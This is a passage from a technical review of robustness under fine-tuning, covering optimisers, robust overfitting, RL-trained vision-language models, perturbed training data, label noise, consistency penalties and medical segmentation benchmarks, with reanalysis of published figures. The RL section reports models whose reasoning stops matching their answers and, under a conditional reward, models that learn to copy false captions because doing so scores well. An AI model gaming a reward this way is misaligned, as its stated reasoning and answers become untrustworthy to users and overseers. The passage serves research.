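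The theory behind the margins is clearer about what Muon might do differently. In a simplified model, the classes form groups, such as breeds of dog. Every input has one component of strength a that its group shares and one of strength b that is specific to its class, with n classes per group. Ruan and colleagues calculate how strongly each optimiser separates the groups compared with the classes inside a group:

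Adam: 1 + an/b

Muon: √(1 + a²n/b²)

For a = b and n = 100, the ratio is 101 for Adam and about 10 for Muon. Adam therefore strongly favours telling dogs from cars over telling one breed from another. The paper proves that the smaller ratio gives a larger average margin at the same training loss. The proof covers only unaltered inputs and idealised versions of the optimisers, so it does not establish a gain in robustness.

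All of this applies to pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions of the language models with Adam. The GPT-2 model pretrained with Muon reached a perplexity of 15.12 on a set of instructions and answers, compared with 16.25 for the other version, but these test texts had no typing errors. A developer might have reason to prefer a model pretrained with Muon, but the experiments don't show whether to fine-tune with Muon as well.

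### Training length and robust overfitting

Training longer and raising the learning rate both let the weights move further, so their effects are hard to separate. Halving the learning rate would probably delay the peak in robust accuracy that Li and colleagues saw near step 400, so comparing two learning rates at the same step could make the lower one look more robust when it has only trained more slowly. Comparing the runs at equal clean accuracy avoids much of this problem.

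Adversarial training has a similar late decline, called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising, while robust accuracy on new pictures peaks and then falls. This differs from the sudden collapse that training on single-step attacks can cause. It also differs from the decline that Li and colleagues observed, because their models never trained on attacked pictures and so could not have memorised them.

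Clean accuracy often keeps improving during robust overfitting, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose that from halfway through training to the end, a model's clean accuracy rises from 82% to 84% while its robust accuracy falls from 50% to 44%. A developer who saves the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy would choose the final model without noticing the drop in robust accuracy.

The simplest remedy is to attack a validation set regularly during training and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Another remedy is to average weights from successive epochs, as in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*.

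Training can also stop too early, as the five-epoch runs in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* showed. A model trained on a small medical dataset could need many epochs and still risk overfitting, since it sees the same few images repeatedly.

### How reinforcement learning differs

Nearly all the fine-tuning in the experiments so far was supervised, meaning that each training example came with a correct answer and training made that answer more probable. For a language model, the usual loss is the sum of −log p over the words of the correct answer, where p is the probability the model gives to each word. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The developer needs a way to check the result but doesn't have to supply the reasoning that leads to it.

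Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied this kind of training for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each question, training proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
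2. A response gets a reward of 1 if it has the right format and the right answer, 0.1 if only the format is right, and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight responses from each reward and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It makes responses with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

Suppose that two responses are right and six are wrong but correctly formatted. The average reward is 0.325, and the standard deviation is 0.39. The right responses score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The reasoning does not affect the reward, so a response with faulty reasoning can still receive the full reward.

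### Ordinary and misleading prompts

The training questions covered spatial relations and counting, and some runs added geometry problems. Zhao and colleagues tested the models at several stages of training on five visual reasoning benchmarks, using ordinary prompts and two kinds of misleading ones. The first kind puts a false caption before the question, such as one stating that a lamp is not above a table when the picture shows that it is. The second kind gives the model an opening passage of reasoning that leans towards a wrong answer, and the model has to continue from there.

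Accuracy rose during training on ordinary prompts and on both kinds of misleading prompt, so by the definition used here, reinforcement learning produced no tradeoff between clean and perturbed accuracy. The paper's abstract describes a different tradeoff, between accuracy and what it calls faithfulness, which is agreement between a response's reasoning and its final answer. Agreement generally declined as training continued, even on ordinary prompts, because the models increasingly gave the right answer after reasoning that pointed to a different one.

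Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the reasoning and the answer matched. On each of the five benchmarks, it and two other judges gave the same verdict on 89% to 94% of responses, so the measure seems reliable. The measure covers only the written text, so a response can pass even if the reasoning played no part in how the model reached its answer.

Misleading prompts still considerably reduced the accuracy of models trained only on ordinary prompts, despite the improvement during training. In a control experiment on publicly released models, adding the uninformative caption "This is an image" barely changed accuracy, while correct captions raised it and false captions lowered it, which shows that the caption's content is responsible. Offering "I'm not sure" as an extra option did not help and tended to lower accuracy further, so the errors are not simply forced guesses.

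Training on altered prompts raised accuracy with false captions close to the level on ordinary prompts, where accuracy stayed about the same as without the alterations. In these runs, 40% of the spatial and counting questions came with an added caption or opening passage of reasoning, half of them correct and half wrong. The mixture was necessary because a model trained only on false captions could learn to reject every caption without using the picture. The benefit was smaller for misleading reasoning, perhaps because the model continues it as if it were its own.

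Agreement between reasoning and answer still declined in these runs, so Zhao and colleagues tried giving the reward for a correct answer only if the judge also found that the reasoning supported it. This preserved agreement, but combining it with the altered prompts made training unstable, and some models began to copy the caption even when it was false. In one test, the picture showed carrot sticks but the caption falsely mentioned celery sticks. The model trained only with altered prompts described the scene without relying on the caption and answered correctly, while the model also trained with the conditional reward repeated the caption and answered "celery sticks".

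Under that reward, copying the caption can be a better strategy than working from the picture. Half of the captions in training were correct, so a model that always copied them would give a correct and consistent response about half the time. Copying is better if the model would succeed less often than that by using the picture. Results varied widely between runs, sometimes by more than the effects of the training data, so small differences between data mixtures are uncertain.

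### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The training experiments of Zhao and colleagues did not compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether supervised fine-tuning on the same questions would have made the models more or less robust. The five released models in the study don't provide a clean comparison either. All of them started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but several went through supervised training before reinforcement learning, and their data and rewards differ. They were also not consistently better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary prompts. On one benchmark of multi-step reasoning questions, the original model scored 61.2% and the five reasoning models scored between 50.2% and 58.3%.

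Supervised training on written reasons did produce high agreement between reasons and verdicts in the prompt-safety experiment. Alderete and colleagues report that a classifier given only the decoders' reasons, with the verdict words hidden, recovered the verdict for more than 97% of test prompts. But those decoders wrote the verdict first and then a single sentence to justify it, which is much easier to keep consistent than a long chain of reasoning that comes before the answer. A fair test would use the same pretrained model, questions and response format for both kinds of training, tune each learning rate separately, and compare perturbed accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

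## Experiments on adding perturbed data to fine-tuning

Adversarial training creates new attacks on the training examples at every step. It takes less compute to alter the inputs once, for example with typing errors or rephrased sentences, and then fine-tune as usual with the correct answers unchanged. Liu and colleagues tried this with language models that write Python. Their results make it possible to separate the effect of the altered data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

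### Code models and altered instructions

The original training set contains 30,087 programming instructions with reference answers, a little over half of them in Python. Liu and colleagues altered the wording of the instructions in nine ways:

- **Character level:** adding random typing errors, swapping letters within words, and changing letter case.
- **Word level:** inserting synonyms, replacing words with synonyms, and changing word endings.
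- **Sentence level:** translating the text into another language and back, and rewriting it in the past or the future tense.

The researchers made 32 altered training sets by using these methods singly and together, in different proportions and amounts. They fine-tuned six base models on each of these and on the original set, which gave 33 variants per base model and 198 in total. The six include CodeLlama-7B twice, loaded at two levels of numerical precision. They used full fine-tuning for the two smallest models and LoRA for the rest.

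The table gives average scores on HumanEval. The altered problems and the altered training data both mix all nine methods.

| Models | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the original instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuned on altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on altered problems by 20 points. Switching to altered instructions added only half a point more and lowered accuracy on clean problems by one point.

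That half-point average gain comes entirely from the two versions of CodeLlama-7B, which gained 3.9 and 1.7 points on altered problems. The other four models lost 0.6 points on average. CodeLlama-7B was trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with two epochs at 0.00002 for the others, which may explain the difference. Of the six models, three showed a tradeoff, two did worse on both measures, and one did slightly better on both.

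The paper's most striking statistical result, a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ across 120 pairs, comes from comparing fine-tuned models with base models, so it is evidence for fine-tuning but not for altering the training data. Another test compares altered with original training data, and the paper reports p = 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for character-level test sets. The exponent is probably a misprint, because the smallest p-value this test can produce with 24 pairs is about 10⁻⁷, and the test statistic in the same table corresponds to a p-value just below 0.001.

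Code quality followed the same pattern as accuracy. Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, gave the fine-tuned models an average of 6.67 out of 10 and the base models 6.00. Altering the training instructions made little difference to this score.

### Why the base models failed

The base models solved a quarter of the original problems, so they can evidently read the HumanEval format, a function header followed by a description of the task. Liu and colleagues do not explain why the same models solved only 6.2% of the altered versions.

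One possible reason is that a base model continues a text in the style it finds, so a careless description leads to careless code. Training on instructions would then help by teaching the model to treat the description as a request. This is probably not the whole explanation, because changes that leave the sentences in good English did nearly as much harm as typing errors. StarCoderBase-1B solved 15.3% of the original problems but only 2.3% after character-level changes such as scrambled letters, 2.9% after word-level changes and 3.4% after sentence-level changes such as a change of tense.

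Such a uniform collapse suggests a cause that all the altered test sets share. Python code depends on line breaks and indentation, and a base model has to continue exactly from where the prompt stops. If the program that altered the descriptions also disturbed the layout, the base models might produce code that does not run, while fine-tuned models might recover by writing the function in their usual format. The paper has no experiment that tests this. A simple check would be to pass the original descriptions through the same program without changing any words and retest the base models. If their scores still collapsed, much of the 20-point gain would be recovery from a formatting problem.

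Some alterations may also change the task. In the paper's example, the original task is to check whether a list "contains any two numbers that are closer to each other" than a threshold. In the altered version, the program must check that "any two numbers are closer together", which could mean that every pair must be close. A program written for that reading fails the unit tests, even though it follows the altered description.

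### Which alterations transfer

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of alteration helps with others. The table shows accuracy for StarCoderBase-1B, with a column for each kind of fine-tuning data.

| Test problems | Original | Character | Word | Sentence | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Character-level changes | 14.3% | 15.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
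| Word-level changes | 18.4% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Sentence-level changes | 18.9% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Mixed changes | 17.9% | 14.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 17.7% |

Character-level training gained 1.3 points on character-level changes but lost two to three and a half points on everything else. Even on word-level changes, word-level training scored almost two points lower than training on the original instructions. Of the altered training sets, the mixed set had the best overall results, gaining 2.3 points on character-level changes and losing 1.1 on the original problems.

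Based on relative degradation, Liu and colleagues recommend character-level, word-level and mixed alterations, and consider sentence-level training the weakest. Word-level training has the lowest relative degradation on three of the four altered test sets, but only because it lowered clean accuracy so much. Sentence-level training yields more correct answers than word-level training on all four altered test sets, and more than character-level training on three.

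The character-level gain seems to come mainly from changes of letter case. The model trained on original instructions scored 17.5% on problems with random typing errors and 18.7% on problems with swapped letters, and none of the three character-level training sets improved either score. On problems with changed case, the same model scored 14.8%, and all three sets raised this to between 16.0% and 16.3%. Capital letters were also the most damaging change in the prompt-safety experiment, so letter case may deserve more attention than spelling.

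Most of these differences amount to fewer than four HumanEval problems, and the grid covers only one small model. The results are a reason to prefer mixed alterations when the errors users will make are unknown, but they are too limited to rank the individual levels.

### The share and amount of altered data

To find out how much altered data to use, Liu and colleagues trained the models on mixtures in which 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the instructions had mixed alterations. They drew each intermediate mixture at random three times. Clean accuracy fell by less than five points over the whole range, and relative degradation fell by up to 20 points. They recommend altering 50% to 70% of the instructions.

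The evidence for an optimum in that range is weak. Relative degradation did not change steadily with the share of altered data, and it varied with the random draw. CodeLlama-7B had the largest improvement, 19.6 points with 70% altered data, but it also improved by 17.0 points with 100%. If clean accuracy were the same in both cases, the 2.6-point difference would amount to about one and a half problems.

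The amount of data had a larger effect. With the share of altered instructions fixed at 60%, training sets of a quarter or half the original size lowered clean accuracy by 15% to 25% and raised relative degradation by 20% to 40%. Doubling the size reduced relative degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six models, with little change in clean accuracy. Tripling it brought no further improvement except in CodeGen-2B.

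More data can therefore improve robustness without a tradeoff, at least up to a point. But at a fixed number of epochs, doubling the data also doubles the number of weight updates, so the benefit may come from longer training. The larger sets contain more instructions than the original 30,087, so they presumably repeat tasks in different wordings. Liu and colleagues suggest that tripling the data dilutes the informative alterations. But the share of altered instructions stayed at 60%, so repetition seems a more likely cause than dilution.

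Adding perturbed data does not always reduce clean accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned general language models on sets of instructions and varied the share with altered wording. On unaltered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did best after training entirely on altered instructions, scoring 66.0% and 78.6%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen-7B scored 0.6 points higher after training on 75% altered instructions than on the originals. These gains are modest, but they contrast with the average loss in the code models.

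### A dose-response curve for corruption

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) also varies the amount of corruption, but does so by corrupting every training input and changing how much of each one is damaged. The model is a transformer with about four million parameters and attention layers but no feed-forward networks, trained to predict the next number in sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8.

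The model first learned from intact sequences only. It predicted 99.9% of intact sequences correctly, but accuracy fell to 95% with a tenth of the numbers replaced by zeros, 67% with three tenths and 23% with half. Garg and Beck then fine-tuned copies of the model on sequences with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the numbers replaced by zeros. The correct answer was always the original next number. They tested each copy with zeros and with two kinds of wrong number that it had not seen in fine-tuning.

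| Corruption in fine-tuning | Accuracy on intact sequences |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 60.0% |

Robustness was measured as the amount of corruption at which accuracy falls to 50%. Fine-tuning at 50% corruption raised this threshold from 40% to 90% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning at 70% corruption raised it less and clearly reduced clean accuracy. Fine-tuning at 70% therefore trades clean accuracy for robustness relative to no fine-tuning, but it is worse than fine-tuning at 50% on both measures.

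Accuracy probably declines sharply because heavy corruption removes the patterns most useful on intact inputs. In a sequence with a constant step, two neighbouring numbers are enough to predict the next. When half the numbers are replaced at random, a quarter of neighbouring pairs remain intact, but when 90% are replaced, only one pair in a hundred does, so the model gets little practice with them. Garg and Beck also chose the stage of training with the lowest loss on corrupted validation sequences, which would not reveal a fall in clean accuracy. Adding intact sequences to the training and validation sets might have prevented some of the decline.

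They link the gain in robustness to a more linear response to damage. Let h be the model's internal signal for a clean input, e the change that corruption causes in it, and g the score of the correct answer. Moving a fraction α of the way from the clean signal to the corrupted one changes the score by approximately

g(h + αe) − g(h) ≈ α · ∇g·e + ½α² · eᵀHe

where ∇g is the gradient and H contains the curvatures. The second term is the departure from a straight line. At the final layer of the pretrained language models they studied, the full departure was roughly six to eight times as large for inputs that the model got wrong as for inputs it got right despite the corruption. Fine-tuning the small model reduced the departure for a given size of change, most strongly at about 50% corruption. This is a correlation, so a straighter response may be a consequence of robustness and not its cause.

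The curve held only partly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary language model about two thousand times larger. Garg and Beck fine-tuned it on text with missing words, misspelled words, words replaced by function words such as "the", or irrelevant added sentences. This generally improved robustness, but no single amount of perturbed data was best. The gains were clearest in finding answers in a passage and smaller for multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Irrelevant sentences did little harm to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

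It is also harder in language to define corruption that leaves the right answer unchanged. One science question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands. With half the text removed, it reads "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" The answer options are intact and the answer key still has "dry palms", but the question no longer determines that answer. Training on such examples may mainly teach a model to guess from the options.

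### Noise in inputs and noise in labels

When an altered input no longer leads to its answer, the example is effectively mislabelled. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, compared mislabelled examples with misspelled and ungrammatical ones. They fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. In 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples, they made one of three changes:

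- **Wrong labels:** reversing the verdict on a review, or substituting an answer or translation from another example.
- **Typing errors:** changing one character in about 10% of the words in the input.
- **Grammatical errors:** changing verbs and articles in the input, as in "the food were terrible", at a rate of about 15% of words.

The results below are from changing 40% of the examples. Reviews are scored by accuracy. Answers and translations are scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference text.

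| Task and model | No noise | Wrong labels | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
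| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong labels lowered every score, by up to 37 points, while errors in the input usually changed scores by less than two points. The one large gain from typing errors, for GPT-2 on questions, is doubtful because the same model scored about 35 with errors in 20% or 30% of the examples. Typing errors improved performance in only 12 of the 27 combinations of model, task and amount, although Li and Sen write that they mostly improved it. The published version covers five models and four tasks, and its abstract more cautiously describes occasional mild benefits.

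The mathematics of the loss explains much of the difference. Suppose that a model gives the correct verdict on a review a probability p. With the usual loss, −log p, a correctly labelled example raises the score of the correct verdict with a force of 1 − p, and a mislabelled one lowers it with a force of p. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the average force is

0.6 · (1 − p) − 0.4 · p = 0.6 − p

For an undecided model, with p = 0.5, this is 0.1, compared with 0.5 when all the labels are right. The push to learn is therefore a fifth as strong at the start, and learning stops at p = 0.6, when the two sides balance. A model that learned this perfectly would lose no accuracy, because the correct verdict is still the more probable one. But the margin is small, and a slight error or a few memorised wrong labels can reverse it.

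This makes the outcome depend heavily on chance. When Li and Sen repeated the review experiment for Llama-2-7B with 40% wrong labels and three other random seeds, the model scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The first score is higher than the score without noise, and the last is far worse than guessing. Which labels are wrong also matters. GPT-2 scored 82.3% when the researchers reversed randomly chosen labels, but 75.5% (the figure in the table) when they reversed the labels of especially influential examples.

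A misspelled review with the right label still trains the model to give the right verdict. Most of its words are intact, and the misspelled ones teach the model to handle errors. Li and Sen also computed the loss only on the answer. Including the input text in the loss would have trained the models to predict misspellings.

However, the two kinds of noise were not added in equal amounts. Typing errors in 10% of the words of 40% of the examples affect about 4% of all input words, while wrong labels replace 40% of all answers. A fairer comparison would remove similar amounts of information about the task. Garg and Beck's small model lost 40 points of clean accuracy after training at 90% corruption, so input noise can also be very damaging at high levels.

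LoRA did not protect against wrong labels in this study. With 40% of the labels wrong, GPT-2 scored 73.9% on reviews when fine-tuned with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. Li and Sen cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which parameter-efficient methods generally resisted label noise better, so the effect may depend on the model and the settings.

Li and Sen tested only on clean inputs. Their experiment therefore measures how much accuracy on those inputs falls when the training data is noisy, but not whether training on typing errors helps with mistyped inputs. The results suggest that checking labels is more urgent for developers than correcting spelling.

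### Penalising changes in the output

Training on altered inputs gives a model the right answer for each version but does not directly require its outputs to agree. Consistency training adds this requirement by penalising differences between the model's outputs on a clean input and an altered copy. TRADES does much the same for images, but it looks for the worst alterations an attacker could find, while the alterations here are ordinary errors and rephrasings.

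Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, applied a form of it to LoRA models that summarise articles. They argue that an altered article often leaves most of a summary unchanged but distorts one important part, such as a number, a medical condition or the conclusion. A penalty averaged over the whole summary can miss this. Their method, S²R², works in four steps:

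1. Run the model on the clean article and on the altered one, with the same reference summary as the target.
2. Split the summary at punctuation marks and average the model's internal signals over each segment.
3. Match the segments from the two runs so that the total difference in meaning is as small as possible, and compute the drift d of each segment.
4. Add a penalty for the average drift and a second one that depends mostly on the largest drift.

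For U segments, the penalty is

L_sem = (1/U) · Σ dᵤ + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · dᵤ)

where a larger β puts more weight on the worst segment. Suppose that a summary has four segments and β is 10. If each segment drifts by 0.14, the penalty is 0.42. If three drift by 0.02 and one by 0.50, the average is still 0.14, but the penalty rises to 0.64.

S²R² also limits the growth of the LoRA matrices in the attention layers. If a perturbation changes the input to an adapted layer by ε, it changes the output by εW₀ + εBAᵀ, in the paper's notation. Fine-tuning cannot change the first term, because W₀ is frozen, but keeping A and B small limits the second.

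The experiments compared S²R² with R3F and SMART, two older methods that penalise changes in the output as a whole. The combined score, where lower is better, gives a weight of 0.8 to the change in meaning between the summaries of the clean and the altered article, 0.1 to the relative loss of overlap with a reference summary, and 0.1 to the share of words that differ.

| Model and articles | R3F | SMART | S²R² |
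|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 0.583 | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| BART, XSum news | 0.419 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Flan-T5, PubMed research | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.236 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed research | 0.467 | 0.442 | 0.495 |

The last figure differs from the one in the paper, which gives 0.442 for both SMART and S²R². Applying the formula to the paper's measurements gives 0.495 for S²R², the worst of the three. S²R² is clearly ahead only with Flan-T5, and even there its summaries of articles with typos lost 32% of their overlap with the reference, compared with 5% for SMART. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that some of this loss may be harmless rewording. But only about 8% of the words changed, so most of the changed words must have matched the reference.

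The method did better on unfamiliar articles. After training on CNN/DailyMail, BART scored 0.194 on PubMed with S²R² and 0.333 with SMART. After training on XSum, it scored 0.270 on CNN/DailyMail with S²R² and 0.339 with SMART. The paper also reports a score that adds a term for the size of the LoRA update, and S²R² does better in every comparison on this score. This result is less informative because S²R² trains the model to keep that term small.

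None of these scores measures the quality of the clean summaries, so a model that wrote the same summary for every article would score zero, the best possible result. Li, Wang and colleagues describe clean performance as competitive but do not report clean scores, so their results do not show whether S²R² trades accuracy for robustness.

The extra stability also takes more compute, since each training step runs the model on both the clean and the altered article. The researchers tried splitting the summaries by meaning with a separate language model, which took about 60 times as much compute as splitting at punctuation marks, and the segment penalty fell during training with both methods. They did not train versions with only the segment penalty or only the limit on LoRA growth, so it is unclear which of the two improved performance on unfamiliar articles.

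## Experiments on medical image models

Most studies of fine-tuned medical image models train on clean images and add noise, blur or scanner artefacts only in testing. In two 2026 benchmarks with this design, LoRA was the least robust way to adapt a model in one and among the most robust in the other.

### Imitating the faults of medical scanners

The first benchmark, *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses programs to alter test pictures in 40 ways. Twelve of the alterations are general, such as noise, blur, compression and rotation. The other 28 imitate the faults of particular instruments. These include streaks from metal implants in CT scans, MRI scans that are brighter on one side because of uneven magnetic fields, shadows and repeated echoes in ultrasound pictures, reflections and bubbles in endoscope pictures, and variations in stain colour on tissue slides. Each picture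 receives only alterations that suit its type.

Cui and colleagues define the benchmark's five severity levels by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. This gives the levels a common unit, which those of Hendrycks and Dietterich lack. A search program adjusts each alteration until the SSIM is between 0.90 and 0.98 for level 1 and between 0.50 and 0.59 for level 5, although some alterations never reach the level 5 range.

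Images with equal similarity scores can still differ in difficulty. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves almost every edge and lowers the index considerably, but leaves a lesion just as visible. Smoothing away the fine pigment lines in a mole might barely change the index but remove the most useful evidence.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning in segmentation

The main experiments concern segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to a lesion or organ. The score is intersection over union (IoU):

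IoU = area in both outlines / area in at least one outline

If a lesion and the model's outline each cover 1,000 pixels and share 900, the IoU is 900/1,100, or 0.82. Some studies use the Dice score instead, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas and gives 0.90 here.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two medical versions of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object after a user marks it, for example with a box. Across both models, intersection over union (IoU) fell by an average of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. The table breaks this down for the general corruptions. The optic disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup is the hollow at its centre.

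| Model and target | Full fine-tuning, clean IoU | Full fine-tuning, drop | LoRA, clean IoU | LoRA, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, skin lesions | 0.953 | 0.020 | 0.926 | 0.015 |
| MedSAM, brain tumours | 0.878 | 0.022 | 0.762 | 0.014 |
| MedSAM, optic disc | 0.952 | 0.011 | 0.919 | 0.048 |
| MedSAM, optic cup | 0.907 | 0.007 | 0.761 | 0.021 |
| MedSAM, bowel polyps | 0.862 | 0.046 | 0.795 | 0.030 |
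| SAM-Med2D, skin lesions | 0.944 | 0.029 | 0.921 | 0.106 |
| SAM-Med2D, brain tumours | 0.859 | 0.024 | 0.730 | 0.045 |
| SAM-Med2D, optic disc | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.844 | 0.063 |
| SAM-Med2D, optic cup | 0.899 | 0.002 | 0.713 | 0.001 |
| SAM-Med2D, bowel polyps | 0.826 | 0.042 | 0.628 | 0.048 |

Most of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from SAM-Med2D, for which the paper reports average drops of 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning. For MedSAM, the averages are 0.025 and 0.021. LoRA has the smaller drop on skin lesions, brain tumours and polyps, and its average is larger only because of the two eye tasks, which use the same collection of images. On skin lesions, LoRA's drop is a quarter smaller than full fine-tuning's with MedSAM but more than three times as large with SAM-Med2D.

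In Cui and colleagues' table, full fine-tuning has a higher IoU than LoRA on both clean and altered images, so the results for these two methods do not show the clear tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness that the paper describes. LoRA has the lower clean IoU in all ten rows. After subtracting the drops, it also has the lower IoU on corrupted pictures in all ten, by 0.02 to 0.20, and the same is true for the medical alterations. The smallest drop in the table is for LoRA on the optic cup with SAM-Med2D, where its outlines are far worse than those of full fine-tuning with or without corruption.

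The paper also concludes that medical alterations do disproportionate damage, because they make up nine of the 15 most harmful kinds. The averages support this only weakly. With full fine-tuning, MedSAM lost 0.026 under medical alterations and 0.021 under general ones, while SAM-Med2D lost 0.020 and 0.021 respectively. Medical alterations did the most harm to LoRA on the optic disc, where IoU fell by 0.084 with MedSAM and 0.109 with SAM-Med2D.

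Cui and colleagues recommend SAM-Med2D's adapters as a lightweight alternative to full fine-tuning and report an average drop of 0.029 for them. But the five drops they list for adapters average 0.034, slightly more than the 0.032 for training only the decoder, the part of the model that draws the outline. Adapters still score higher than decoder-only training on clean images, and their average IoU on corrupted images is about 0.02 higher.

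### Whether LoRA was undertrained

Cui and colleagues trained every segmentation model at a learning rate of 0.0001, while other studies usually use a much higher rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. For language models, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports best rates of about 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. A shared rate can therefore put one method at a disadvantage, as happened to full fine-tuning in Alderete and colleagues' prompt-safety experiment.

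LoRA appears not to have learned the tasks properly. On clean images, it scored lower than decoder-only training on all five targets with both models. For MedSAM, the average clean IoU was 0.83 with LoRA and 0.90 with decoder-only training. Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *When Adaptation Hurts*, also fine-tuned MedSAM on skin lesions, but their LoRA models beat the decoder-only models. They used the same learning rate for LoRA, 0.0001, with smaller batches, and a rate of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning.

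The low scores may therefore have another cause, such as the rank, which Cui and colleagues do not report for their segmentation models. In *Medical Image Segmentation*, Kutlusan and Li (2026) show how much the rank can matter. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a general image model, to outline skin lesions. They used separate learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning, ran each method three times, and tested the models on three other collections of skin images.

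| Test collection | LoRA's Dice lead at rank 8 | LoRA's Dice lead at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2016 | −0.004 | +0.003 |
| ISIC 2017 | −0.017 | −0.002 |
| PH2 | +0.001 | +0.003 |

Full fine-tuning is significantly better than rank-8 LoRA on both ISIC collections, but rank-32 LoRA is significantly better on one of them and not significantly different on the other. A researcher who tried only rank 8, a common default, would have good statistical evidence for a conclusion that does not hold at rank 32. Kutlusan and Li nearly made the opposite mistake in an early version of their study, where full fine-tuning looked clearly inferior because they had trained it for a fixed 15 epochs with a single learning rate for the whole encoder.

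These differences are much smaller than those in *MedFM-Robust*, and the test images were not corrupted. The results show that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in segmentation. To find out whether it is as robust, Cui and colleagues would need to tune the learning rate and rank for each method and compare the models at equal clean IoU.

### Which part of the model changes

Haralovic and colleagues found a tradeoff when they fine-tuned MedSAM on skin images. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original on four datasets: the skin collection used for fine-tuning, another skin collection, breast ultrasound and mammograms. The original can already segment all of these, so fine-tuning can make it worse at them. The table shows the average change in Dice score.

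| What training changed | Same skin collection | Other skin collection | Breast images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder, full fine-tuning | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |
| Encoder and decoder, LoRA | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
| Encoder only, LoRA | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder only | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |

LoRA in both parts of the model scored about 0.02 higher than full fine-tuning on skin images and 0.16 lower on breast images. This tradeoff would be acceptable for a dermatology clinic but not for a hospital that wanted one model for every department. Restricting LoRA to the encoder avoided most of the loss on breast images but also eliminated the gains on skin images.

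Haralovic and colleagues trace the loss to the decoder. They measured how similar each layer's signals remained to those of the original model. For breast images, similarity in the decoder correlated with performance at about 0.7, while similarity in the encoder showed almost no correlation. However, decoder-only training caused a larger loss on breast images than encoder-only LoRA or full fine-tuning, so the amount of training in the decoder does not predict the loss by itself.

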